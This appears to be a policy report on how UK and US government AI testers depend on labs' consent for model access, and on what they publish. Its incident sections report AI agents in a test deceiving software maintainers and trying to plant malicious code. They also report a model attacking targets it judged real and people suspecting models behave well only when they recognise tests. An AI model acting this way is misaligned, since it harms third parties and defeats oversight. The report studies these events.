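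The European Union regulates AI by law, but its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, needed months of talks before it could start testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 in September 2026, TNW reports. By then Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not get. ENISA does not enforce the EU's AI Act, so its difficulties are weak evidence about what a tester with statutory access would achieve. They do show that a government can have strong AI laws and still have to negotiate for access to a model.

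### Keeping testers apart from regulators

Araujo and colleagues defend the testers' lack of legal powers as a choice with advantages. They think a body that leaves regulation to others can more easily work closely with companies. It can also stay small and quick, because an agency that hands out penalties or licences needs elaborate procedures to treat everyone fairly, and these would slow down a team of experts trying to keep up with AI. It also avoids much of the political fighting over how strictly to regulate an important industry. The testers would concentrate on the science and advise the agencies that make and enforce the rules.

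Araujo and colleagues also give the case for having the same agency test models and regulate them. Its rules might be technically sounder and better suited to the industry, and outside experts might find it easier to take part in making them. The EU's AI Office both evaluates models and enforces the law. Araujo and colleagues still thought most countries would do better to keep their institutes out of regulation.

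Their division of labour also needs a regulator, however, and Britain does not have one for unreleased models. AISI can advise ministers, but no British agency has the power to act on a finding that a new model is too dangerous to release. Separating testing from regulation may have real advantages, but Britain has set up only the testing, which depends on the labs' consent.

Separation might also reassure labs less than its supporters hope. A lab has almost as much reason to be guarded with a tester that passes its findings to a regulator as with the regulator itself. But if the tester withholds its findings to keep the lab's trust, the regulator lacks the best available evidence. A country could compromise by having testers pass on only the most serious findings, but labs would then be most guarded about their most serious problems.

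### What the government learns

DSIT's budget included £240 million to continue AISI's work, and the UK government (2025) describes the institute's testing team as the largest in any government-backed AI body. Early recruits to the British and American institutes included Paul Christiano, who pioneered a way of training models on human feedback, and Geoffrey Irving, known for his research on AI safety. A government that passed a law on frontier models without people like these would have to rely on the labs' claims about what the models could do, or spend the law's first years hiring.

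These skills would help a future regulator if the staff stayed long enough to use them. The Star reports that many gave up far higher pay at AI companies for what some called a "tour of duty", a phrase that suggests they expect to leave. A regulator would also need skills that voluntary testing doesn't teach, such as gathering evidence that would survive a challenge from a lab's lawyers. AISI's staff know how to break a safeguard and help an engineer repair it, but they have had less practice at gathering such evidence because they have never had to force a lab to do anything.

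The case for independent advice is that without its own testers, the government would learn about an unreleased model mostly from the company that wanted to sell it. Rishi Sunak, who founded the AI Security Institute (AISI) as prime minister, told The New York Times, in an article reprinted by The Star, that companies can't be left to "mark their own homework". AISI lists keeping policymakers informed as one of its three main routes to influence. Beaumont says AISI has run exercises and briefings to help national security officials and other parts of government prepare for new AI abilities. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament in March, Narayan (2026) said AISI also shares what it learns with departments to help protect critical infrastructure.

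Private advice may escape some of the pressure that softens public criticism. A lab cannot punish a tester for a warning it never sees, so an institute that publishes a bland report might still tell the minister plainly what it found. AISI's letter to Burnham in November 2026 was unusual in being public. But secrecy makes it hard to check whether private advice is franker, because outsiders cannot compare what ministers hear with what the public reads. Outsiders also have difficulty knowing what ministers do with the advice. Narayan quoted AISI's figures on hacking to Parliament, so the work reaches him, but a minister can quote a figure to support a decision he has already made.

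### Delayed releases and expensive findings

Government testers need skill to find a flaw that takes a day to fix, but they do not need much power over the lab. A harder test of the influence they gain from access is whether a lab has ever delayed or restricted a model because of what they found.

British officials come close to claiming their work has this effect. The AI Security Institute (AISI) says it can support companies' "safety-related decisions", and the UK government says the institute's findings help companies take account of risk when deciding on deployment. Neither names a release that a lab delayed, restricted or cancelled because of a test, and OpenAI and Anthropic name none in their accounts of the 2025 work. OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 while AISI was still testing their safeguards, and it presented the work as a continuing collaboration not tied to any single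 launch.

The labs say that testing changed what they released. Narayan told Parliament that labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic had addressed "a large number" of vulnerabilities before release. This is the main practical argument for pre-deployment access. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* points out that AISI can still find problems in a later review, but too late for the lab to change the safeguards before launch. The benefit doesn't always depend on early access, though. CAISI used its early look at ChatGPT Agent to learn how the system worked, but it attacked the version that was already on sale.

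The lack of a known launch delay is hard to interpret. A lab might fix a flaw in a day and have no need to postpone the launch, or it might postpone the launch without explaining why. A release after a test is not necessarily a failure either, since the testers may have found nothing that justified waiting.

Still, each known success involved a weakness in security or safeguards that the lab wanted to fix anyway, because an attack would have harmed its customers and its reputation. The interests of lab and public diverge more when a finding has no easy fix. For example, testers might conclude that a model is so good at designing pathogens that no available safeguard is enough, or that making it safe would take three more months while a competitor launches. The most expensive response on record is Anthropic's redesign of its safeguards, and the company reported no lost sales or missed launch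 as a result. The 2025 work is therefore weak evidence of what a lab would do if a finding meant giving up a product.

Models also reach the public with weaknesses that skilled testers can find. The Star reports that AISI has found major gaps in every leading model it has tested, and that in 2026 its staff took about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot. AISI reports such gaps to the companies, which try to fix them. No safeguard is perfect, and a lab may reasonably tolerate a weakness known only to experts. But the risk falls partly on everyone else, and the tester can only advise the lab.

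Defenders of access by consent can answer that shutting testers out would make findings that are expensive for the lab less likely, without giving testers any more power over them. A tester that learns of a grave danger before release can at least warn the government, which could then put pressure on the lab in ways the tester cannot. This is a good argument for keeping access while no better arrangement exists, but a much weaker one against giving someone the power to act on the warning.

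### Will the access last?

Everything the defenders describe depends on the labs continuing to provide their models. After Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI in September 2026, Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute called a British strategy relying on AISI beyond the next two years "unserious". His reasons concern American power more than AISI's competence. He argues that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, and could see a British-led network of institutes that depends on early access to American models as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. He called Anthropic's decision "just the start of what is to come", according to TNW.

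Some evidence supported him. In June the American government temporarily restricted exports of Mythos 5 and another Anthropic model, Fable 5, which cut off foreign users. In July the Carnegie Endowment (2026), an international affairs research organisation, wrote that it was unclear whether Britain would have access to the most important AI capabilities, and on what terms. Later in September, the White House asked labs to withhold new models from AISI.

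There are several answers to McBride. Only days before the news about Mythos 5.1, AISI had done pre-release testing of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, so the labs were not acting together at that point. TNW suggested that Anthropic's next launch would show whether it had made an exception or adopted a policy. The result did not clearly show either, because Anthropic withheld a second model after the White House had intervened, and AISI soon regained access. Washington had shown that it could shut AISI out but was also willing to let it back in.

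The US also has something to lose by excluding AISI. Miles Brundage, the former OpenAI policy researcher, noted that the British institute has more overall capacity than CAISI. A larger allied team that shares its findings can help American agencies learn what their own companies' models can do. That gives Washington a reason to tolerate British testing, though that reason will weaken if CAISI grows or if American officials come to see AISI as a rival. Cavanaugh and Camilleri admire AISI but agree that it can no longer take early access for granted, and they want it to develop work that does not depend on the labs' goodwill.

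McBride objects to a strategy for Britain, so his argument does not apply to CAISI, and it gives AISI no reason to stop testing while it still can. If he is right and AISI eventually loses access, OpenAI will not undo the repairs it made in 2025, and AISI's staff will still know how to attack a safeguard. But their knowledge of what the newest models can do will go out of date within months, and ministers rely on that knowledge to judge whether the next release is dangerous.

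## Have the testers held back? The public record from 2023 to 2026

If fear of losing access softens criticism, we would expect testers to report fewer faults where they need a lab's consent, to lose access after criticising a lab, and to write more mildly over time. AISI's first year fits this pattern fairly well, but most of what it did in 2026 does not. CAISI has published so little about American models that its record is much harder to judge.

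### The promise at Bletchley

At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, 11 countries and the leading AI companies agreed to "collaborate on safety evaluations", according to AISI's *Fourth progress report* (2024). A lab could keep that promise without giving testers any unreleased models, for example by sharing its own results or helping AISI test a product already on sale. The phrase also doesn't specify which models the agreement covered or how long before launch the testers would get them. Sources name different companies. AISI gave Meta, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI as examples, while the Ada Lovelace Institute, which understood the companies to have promised pre-deployment access, named Microsoft and left out Meta.

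According to press reports cited by the Ada Lovelace Institute in 2024, three of four companies had not given AISI their latest models before release. AISI's own account from May of that year is consistent with this, as AISI mentioned only one frontier model that it had tested before the developer deployed it. AISI nevertheless praised "real engagement from the leading companies" and promised to share more in due course. It did not name the lab that had supplied the model or mention that any lab had failed to supply one.

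This looks like softening, but the government had its own reason to be polite. AISI was writing shortly before a second summit, in Seoul, which Britain was co-hosting, and ministers were unlikely to want to announce there that the Bletchley agreement was going badly.

AISI published its first technical results at the same time. In April 2024 it had tested several publicly available language models and found that their safeguards failed against even basic jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to ignore its safety rules. It did not name the models. AISI needed no permission to test public products, so a lack of consent cannot explain the anonymity. It may have wanted to stay on good terms with labs whose next models it hoped to test. It may also have thought its methods too new to support a public ranking, since it called the work a baseline exercise. Without the names, customers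 could not tell which model had the weakest safeguards, and no lab had to answer for its own result.

### Which models AISI names

That November, AISI began naming the models in its results. The table lists the posts on AISI's blog up to 25 November 2026 that reported tests of a model and named it in the title or summary. It also includes the August 2026 incident report, which named two models in its text.

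| Date | Models | Developer | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | Anthropic | Pre-release test with the American institute |
| December 2024 | o1 | OpenAI | Pre-release test with the American institute |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | Misaligned behaviour |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | Hacking ability |
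| Spring 2026 | GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | Hacking ability |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Chinese developers | Hacking ability |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Chinese developer | Hacking ability, tested with CAISI |
| August 2026 | Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | Anthropic and OpenAI | Unsanctioned actions during a test |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Unsanctioned attacks in simulations |
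| October 2026 | Mythos 5 | Anthropic | Causes of the behaviour reported in August |

Eight of the ten posts concern OpenAI or Anthropic, whose consent AISI needs, and two concern Chinese developers. A tester that avoided naming the labs it depends on would have produced the opposite pattern. But AISI exists mainly to test the frontier labs' models, so the count partly reflects how it spends its time. AISI was also free to be harsh about the Chinese models and wasn't. It reported that they trailed the American ones, by four to seven months in the case of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

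Testers can name a model without criticising it. In April 2026 AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated 32-step attack on a computer network. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in three of ten attempts, according to TNW. GPT-5.5 became the second a few weeks later, and AISI took this as a sign that the recent gains in hacking ability were not confined to one family of models, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. These results are alarming, but a lab has little reason to object to them, because they show customers that its model is among the most capable in the world.

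When AISI reported faults, it was more likely to leave out the names. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 covered more than 30 models, all of them still vulnerable to jailbreaks, according to MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025). Protection "still varies across companies", according to a summary carried by DIGIT, a technology news site, but the summary did not name the companies with the weakest protection. In July 2026 AISI announced that it had found cheating in all its evaluations of hacking ability, but it did not name a model in the title or summary. The post of November 2025 is a partial exception, because it named the three Claude models that AISI was testing for misaligned behaviour, one of them not yet released.

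Google is missing from the table. According to eWeek, Narayan told Parliament in July 2026 that AISI had pre-deployment access to recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. Yet no title or summary on AISI's blog mentions a test of a named Google model. AISI may have found nothing it thought worth a post, or Google's terms of access may be stricter. A critic could also point to AISI's growing research partnership with Google DeepMind, which one of the blog's posts celebrates.

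### The report of August 2026

In August AISI reported serious faults in AI systems it named. On 28 July its security team had noticed unusual traffic leaving one of its testing systems. A week later AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) described what several AI agents had done while trying to solve a hacking challenge on a simulated network.

AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the test that affected real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real software project and deceived its maintainers. They refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

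AISI published figures for each model that made one supplier look much worse than another. Mythos 5 misbehaved in about 21% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in about 3%. AISI could have reported only the total without naming the models, as it had in 2024. It cautioned that most of the 19 actions came from one agent pursuing one line of attack, so they are not 19 independent failures.

Still, AISI risked less than usual by being candid that week. OpenAI had disclosed on 21 July that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic had disclosed three incidents on 30 July, so neither lab could be very surprised to be named in another such report. AISI could not easily have kept quiet either, because the attacks had come from its machines and it had to tell GitHub, which hosted the software project, and others whom the agents had approached. Naming the models also shifted some of the blame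 away from AISI.

However, AISI took much of the blame itself. It admitted that it had left internet access open for too long as models improved, that nobody was watching the test in real time, and that a mistake in some of the instructions had led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable by fair means. It also reported that the agent had misbehaved in some runs even when it had everything it needed. A tester trying to protect Anthropic would have left that out, which counts against reading the admissions as a way to shield the lab.

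### Why Anthropic kept back Mythos 5.1

On 1 September, four weeks after the report, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI first. According to TNW, the *Financial Times* called this the first time a lab had withheld a major model from the institute before launch. That appears to conflict with the press reports of 2024, unless the newspaper was counting only from when early access became routine.

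The timing and the difference between the two labs are both consistent with retaliation. Anthropic, whose model had taken 17 of the 19 actions, withheld its next model from AISI, while OpenAI, whose model had taken two, let AISI test GPT-6 Astra before releasing it in the same week. Anthropic gave no public reason for leaving AISI out.

Anthropic's launch announcement said that Mythos 5.1 was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that the company was coordinating with the American government to extend access to domestic and foreign partners. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, discusses this alongside a *Politico* report from 24 September. *Politico* reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. A senior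 American official said the aim was to secure American systems first, and called this "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". A British official confirmed the request the next day.

Several other facts suggest that Washington influenced Anthropic's decision. TNW reports that British officials saw the decision as falling into line with the Trump administration. The EU's cybersecurity agency did not get Mythos 5.1 either, though it had published nothing comparable to AISI's report. Anthropic also had good reason to avoid annoying the White House, which in June had cut off foreign users from two of Anthropic's models.

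On 22 September, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5. According to the reports that Kelly cites, AISI would get none of these models for the time being. OpenAI's behaviour is hard to explain as revenge, because AISI had criticised it only lightly in August and OpenAI had cooperated with AISI since.

Anthropic also drew attention to AISI's report. Eight days after releasing Mythos 5.1, it published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), a review of four other cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. In the review, Anthropic linked to AISI's report and promised to examine those transcripts too.

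The White House's request is much more likely than retaliation to be the main cause. It explains both labs' behaviour in late September and the wording of Anthropic's announcement, whereas retaliation explains only Anthropic's timing and its silence. But if the policy covered every new frontier model, AISI should not have been able to test GPT-6 Astra before its release, unless American agencies had already finished testing it. *Politico* also reported the request more than three weeks after Mythos 5.1 came out, so the White House may have made it after Anthropic made its decision. And a lab that resented AISI's report might have welcomed an excuse.

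On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that the administration had reversed its decision, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The often-quoted figure of 17 days is the time between the first press reports of the request and of its reversal. If the same policy kept Mythos 5.1 from AISI, the interruption lasted nearly six weeks.

The day after the *Telegraph* report, Narayan confirmed that AISI was testing the latest generation of models. But between then and 25 November, AISI published no evaluation on its blog that named a newly released frontier model, so readers could not tell from the blog which models it had tested before launch. At the end of November, Burnham was still offering the labs AISI's help with independent evaluation, which suggests that the labs could still decide whether to give it access.

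### What AISI published while it was shut out

On 28 September, while its access to new models from both labs was in doubt, AISI published a post titled "GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations". A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people will later install. AISI found that Astra made such attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models.

The finding was awkward for OpenAI, which had presented Astra as an improvement. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in the company's own tests, Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. Both findings can be true, since a model may break fewer rules in general and still break one important rule more often. But customers who read only OpenAI's overview would have got a more favorable picture of Astra than those who also read AISI's finding.

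AISI had less to fear from speaking out once it had lost access, so the post might not show how freely it would speak while it was still testing. But it was trying to get back in and needed OpenAI's goodwill to do so. Less than two weeks after the post, the White House withdrew its objection, and Narayan announced that testing had resumed. If OpenAI took offence, it did not visibly retaliate.

AISI's post also came 25 days after OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September. AISI described its evaluation as new, so it may have run the simulations after launch. If it had found the problem in its pre-release tests, people would have used Astra for more than three weeks before AISI told them about it.

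### Has the language grown milder?

AISI's language about safeguards did become friendlier between 2024 and 2025. In May 2024 it stressed that even basic jailbreaks worked. In the government's announcement of the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, titled *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, Narayan spoke of working directly with developers to find and fix vulnerabilities. The summary carried by DIGIT said that "huge strides are being made".

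But the 40-fold rise in the effort needed to break some safeguards suggests that the models had changed too. If testers wrote more favorably about much stronger safeguards, that isn't evidence that they had become more lenient.

The Mythos 5 incident allows a better comparison, because AISI described it both before and after losing access to Anthropic's new models. In August, AISI wrote of "potentially deceptive behaviours" and urged readers to interpret them "with caution and nuance". It could not yet tell how far the agent had believed its targets were real. On 23 October, in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), AISI treated the same behaviour as an alignment failure, meaning the model had not reliably acted as its developers intended.

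The technical report behind that post, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), is blunter. The researchers recreated the evaluation in simulation and studied the model's reasoning. Mythos 5 often concluded that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said that attacking would harm real people.

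AISI had more evidence in October than in August, which is a good reason to write more firmly. But a nervous institute could easily have stayed vague, since it had already published one report and had only just regained access. Järviniemi and colleagues noted that they had found similar results in other companies' models, which spreads the blame, but they judged the problems particularly prominent in Mythos 5.

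Anthropic did not contest the basic facts. In *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published the same day, it repeated AISI's count of nine runs out of 43 and acknowledged the effect on real people. AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they had tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). They disagreed in public about whether newer models behaved better because training had improved or because the models had recognised the test. This matters to Anthropic's customers because a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test may behave badly when they use it.

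Anthropic's response is the best available evidence on whether labs punish harsh reports, and it is fairly reassuring. But it comes from one lab and concerns an incident for which the tester was partly to blame.

### The findings nobody sees

Outsiders cannot know how many criticisms AISI decided not to publish. By December 2025 it had tested more than 30 models, but the posts in the table named only five of them. Some of the other results were probably dull, and some may have reached the public in other ways. Others may have stayed private because a lab objected, or because someone at AISI guessed that it would. The blog would have the same gap whether AISI had found nothing wrong or had kept quiet about what it found.

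Outsiders can read only the reports that AISI felt able to publish, so those reports probably make it look bolder than it is on average. The same bias affects the evidence about retaliation. If AISI holds back the findings most likely to anger a lab, the labs' calm response to the published ones is weak evidence of how they would respond to the rest.

An outside reviewer can narrow this gap. After the July incident, AISI said it intended to have METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, review what happened. A reviewer with the full transcripts could find out whether AISI had left out anything serious about that incident, but would learn nothing about the models AISI tested without incident. For those, the best check is for another tester to examine the same model and publish more than AISI did.

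### The letter to Burnham

On 29 November 2026, AISI's directors sent the prime minister, Andy Burnham, a letter that shows some of what ministers hear. Burnham read parts of it to a parliamentary committee the day after he received it. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) gives a transcript of the exchange.

AISI's directors wrote a letter telling Burnham that AI companies were now using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They were highly uncertain how far the process would go, including whether AI could eventually build more capable AI without any human involvement. Their main conclusion, which they also considered highly uncertain, was that AI might outpace people's ability to supervise and control it if development carried on as it was. AISI published the letter that afternoon at Burnham's request.

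The passages that Burnham read out, and those that The Straits Times quoted, refer to AI companies as a group and criticise none by name. That is natural in a letter about the whole field, but it makes the letter a poor test of whether AISI would criticise a lab it relies on for access. A lab is also unlikely to withdraw a model from testing over a warning that its chief executive partly agrees with, and by then some lab leaders were voicing similar concerns. Burnham told the committee that people in the industry had said intervention was needed and that "even they" were worried about the pace. According to the Prime Minister's Office, he had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind the day before the date of the letter.

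The judgement that current safety techniques have significant limitations is more uncomfortable, since every lab relies on those techniques. But AISI had already addressed the same theme in public. In May it published a report on whether AI systems would become harder to oversee, and in October it set out the technical practices it thought labs most urgently needed. The letter is therefore no evidence that ministers get much franker advice than the public does. It is also an unreliable guide to AISI's private advice, because the directors may have expected the prime minister to publish it.

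### What CAISI publishes

CAISI has published at least four evaluations of named models, two American and two Chinese. It tested the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 jointly with AISI in late 2024, when it was still the US AI Safety Institute. The Chinese evaluations covered DeepSeek's models and, in July 2026, Kimi K3, which it also tested with AISI. Both American evaluations date from Joe Biden's presidency and both Chinese ones from Donald Trump's. These are very few compared with the more than 40 evaluations that CAISI had completed by May 2026. The public learned of its most striking known discovery about an American product, the security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, mainly through OpenAI.

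Critics attribute the silence to CAISI needing a lab's consent to test unreleased American models, but not downloadable Chinese ones. They are probably partly right. But AISI depends on the same labs, and it named their models in five posts in 2026. The American institute also depended on their consent in 2024, when it did publish.

A political motive fits the timing better. An administration that wants America to lead in AI benefits from an official finding that Kimi K3 trails the best American models, but not from its own testers embarrassing OpenAI. Former officials have described informal reporting to the White House, which would give the administration a way to convey these preferences. No public document shows an order to keep findings about American labs quiet, so the case for this explanation rests on motive and timing.

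Security is also a plausible reason for secrecy. A detailed account of how well an American model breaks into networks could help a foreign government decide what to steal or copy. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in August the White House chose not to publish even its framework for evaluating frontier models. Yet security is a better reason for leaving out details than for publishing nothing. AISI told the public that Mythos Preview had completed a 32-step attack, but did not explain how to repeat it. And a weakness in a downloadable model is in one respect more dangerous to reveal than one in a model that runs only on the developer's servers, because the developer cannot repair the copies people already have.

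The change of administration probably explains more of CAISI's pattern than fear of the labs does, with security concerns also contributing to its silence. Testing a downloadable model from an American company would make this easier to judge. If CAISI published a frank report on that model, the labs' control over access would look like a larger part of the reason for its silence about their unreleased models. If it tested the model and published nothing, its own government would look like the main reason.

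## Who controls what the public learns from a test

AISI and CAISI have published their own reports on only a small share of the models they have tested. Some of the other results were made public by labs, in reports on the whole field or by ministers, and different people decided what to include in each case.

### Where a finding can go

Suppose two weeks before a model's launch, testers discover a trick that makes it explain how to break into a hospital's network, and they tell the lab. The public may then hear about it in several ways, or not at all.

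| Route | Who writes it | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| The tester's own report | The tester | The tester and its government, and the lab if the access agreement allows it |
| A paragraph in the system card | The lab | The lab |
| A report on trends across many models | The tester | The tester and its government; whether labs have a say is not public |
| A private briefing to ministers | The tester | The officials who pass it on, and ministers if they publish it |
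| No disclosure | Nobody | Anyone who knows of the finding and is free to reveal it |

The public learns most from the tester's own report, because the people who found the flaw choose the words and can name the model. In a system card, the lab makes those choices. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), a collection of labs' answers about their safety practices, OpenAI said that it reports outside testers' findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant", which leaves OpenAI to judge when that is. A tester can publicly correct a paragraph that is wrong, but a tester that fears losing access may not challenge one that is accurate but flattering. System cards are timely, though. Customers could read the one for GPT-6 Astra at launch, 25 days before AISI published its warning about the model.

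A trends report shields individual labs from criticism even if nobody censors it. Readers of AISI's trends report could learn whether safeguards were improving in general, but not which product to avoid.

A lab can't edit a briefing it never sees, but ministers decide whether anyone else reads it. The November letter became public because Burnham wanted it to. If a finding isn't reported in any of these ways, outsiders may not be able to tell whether the tester received the model.

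### Two accounts of the same model

When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, customers had to take the company's word that it had dealt with a known jailbreak, because AISI was unable to check the launch version properly. AISI's experts had found a universal jailbreak, which works on many kinds of request, after six hours. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), OpenAI responded that it had dealt with the problem and that its own campaigns of outside testing had confirmed that the launch version blocked every serious hacking jailbreak they had verified.

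Nobody hid the jailbreak, and OpenAI may well have fixed it, as Transformer accepts. But customers were about to use the launch version, and AISI could confirm only that an earlier version had failed. OpenAI could have delayed the launch until AISI had finished testing.

OpenAI's overview of GPT-6 Astra and AISI's later post left readers with different impressions, although both may have been accurate. OpenAI could make the model look better just by emphasising a different measurement, without suppressing anything AISI had written.

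OpenAI's account of CAISI's 2025 work on ChatGPT Agent is almost the only one available, because NIST (2025) left the details to the companies. OpenAI was fairly candid about how often CAISI's attack had worked, but if it had omitted that figure, readers of the official notice would not have known that anything was missing.

These three cases all involve OpenAI and are too few to show how labs usually treat testers' findings. Anthropic repeated AISI's figures accurately when it responded to the report on Mythos 5, but AISI had already published them.

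### What the agreements allow

Outsiders would understand these cases better if they could read the access agreements, but no full text of an agreement between a lab and either government appears to be public. The American agreements are memorandums of understanding, which NIST announced in general terms in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* in August 2024 and *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* in May 2026. The announcements describe the work that the two sides will do together, but outsiders would need the agreements themselves to see who may publish what.

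It is therefore unclear whether a lab may comment on a government tester's draft, demand cuts or block publication. Comments may correct mistakes and improve the report, but a veto lets the lab decide what the public learns. AISI's critical posts of August and September 2026 suggest that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had a veto over findings about a released model, or that they chose not to use it. The posts are weak evidence about the rules for unreleased models, where a lab has much stronger grounds for demanding secrecy.

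The closest thing to a published agreement is a set of excerpts in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), taken from its contracts with private organisations that test its models before release. Assessors may use their work for non-commercial research and academic publication if they reveal no confidential information without permission and OpenAI has reviewed and approved the text in writing. OpenAI says it checks drafts for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and it names METR, Apollo Research and Irregular as assessors that have published after such a review.

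The contract's broad definition of confidential information covers the assessor's own results if they came from a model that OpenAI has not released by the proposed publication date. This applies to individual versions of a model, so results from a prototype can stay confidential after customers have the finished product. Testers working before release often have access only to prototypes. The contract's terms are also confidential, so an assessor who disliked them could not show them to a journalist. Another excerpt is less restrictive. It lets most confidentiality duties lapse after two years, except for trade secrets, and exempts research on publicly available versions.

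These clauses show what a frontier lab asks for when it can, but they may not resemble those AISI signed, because OpenAI describes its work with AISI and CAISI separately and a government has more bargaining power than a small non-profit.

In May 2026 the American government also withdrew some of the little information it had published. Six days after the Commerce Department announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reported that the department had removed the details from its site. The link first led to an error message and later to CAISI's website. According to The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details*, the deleted page had described how the three companies would submit models for review before release and testers would look for vulnerability to cyberattack,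 risks of military misuse and other national-security flaws.

Removing the announcement page kept little secret, since trade publications had already reprinted the text. The redirect to CAISI's site could mean that officials were tidying up a website or that they had second thoughts about publicity. But the page had only summarised the agreements, and when it disappeared, readers could not consult the agreements themselves.

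The White House has also kept its framework for voluntary reviews secret. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reports that people in the industry worried that companies officials had not briefed would not volunteer for a review they knew so little about. It also reports that in September the non-profit Protect Democracy sued to enforce a freedom of information request for the framework and the legal authority behind it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Lori Trahan, a member of Congress co-sponsoring a bill on frontier AI, wants a civilian agency to do this work so that oversight "can be seen and questioned".

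### What confidentiality is good for

Some secrecy makes the public safer. If a tester described the hospital trick before the lab had blocked it, criminals could use it. A report on a model's knowledge of pathogens could teach readers the information that worried the testers. Government testers may also use classified methods, and publishing them would help a hostile state prepare.

Labs also have commercial secrets. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes information that the company will show to evaluators but not to the public, such as details of computing power and training. A lab may show testers more if it trusts them to keep such information private.

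Testing also creates new ways for a model to leak. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts to list seven kinds of security risk, including theft of the model, stolen passwords and access that persists after it should have ended. They argue that labs restrict access partly because there is no agreed way to manage these risks, and that these restrictions leave evaluators without the information they need. The project, which Google supported, covered only private evaluators, but a model is just as valuable to a thief when the copy is held by a government tester.

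Each of these reasons supports a particular kind of secrecy, and some of them expire.

| What needs protecting | What the tester may fairly do | When the reason expires |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw that the lab has not repaired | Delay the report | When the lab has had a fair chance to repair it |
| Dangerous knowledge | State the conclusion and leave out the method | Perhaps never |
| Trade secrets | Leave out details of design and training | When the details become public |
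| Classified methods | Leave out how the testers worked | When the government declassifies them |

Trade secrets are the hardest to handle. A person with knowledge of past dealings with the labs told Reuters that what a lab regards as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what readers need to judge a model's risk. For instance, if a model behaves dangerously because of how the lab trained it, readers of a report that omits the training won't learn why.

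Once a model is on sale, none of these reasons justifies hiding that it was tested. A lab can fairly object before launch that announcing a test would reveal an unannounced product. That objection no longer applies after launch, and stating that AISI tested the model for ten days and will report later would not help an attacker or a rival.

Reporting that a lab declined to submit a model reveals no flaw, method or trade secret. Doing so might embarrass the lab and make it less willing to cooperate next time, but a tester that stays quiet to avoid this is softening its criticism.

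METR, which reviews some of Anthropic's reports on the risks of its models, has found ways to keep evidence secret without misleading readers, by telling them where it is missing. Anthropic gave METR the full text of its report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, including the parts it had removed from the public version. METR (2026) then publicly assessed the removals, including how much Anthropic had taken out and whether its stated reasons were good. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR tries to mark each conclusion that rests on evidence the public can't see. In an earlier pilot, METR (2025) told readers that it could not yet publish Anthropic's answers to a checklist, although it had expected its assessment to depend on the assumptions they covered.

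### How much a reader can infer from silence

An example with invented numbers shows why it matters whether readers know that a test took place. Suppose that 30% of new models have a serious flaw and that a tester always finds it. The tester publishes some of these findings and otherwise stays silent.

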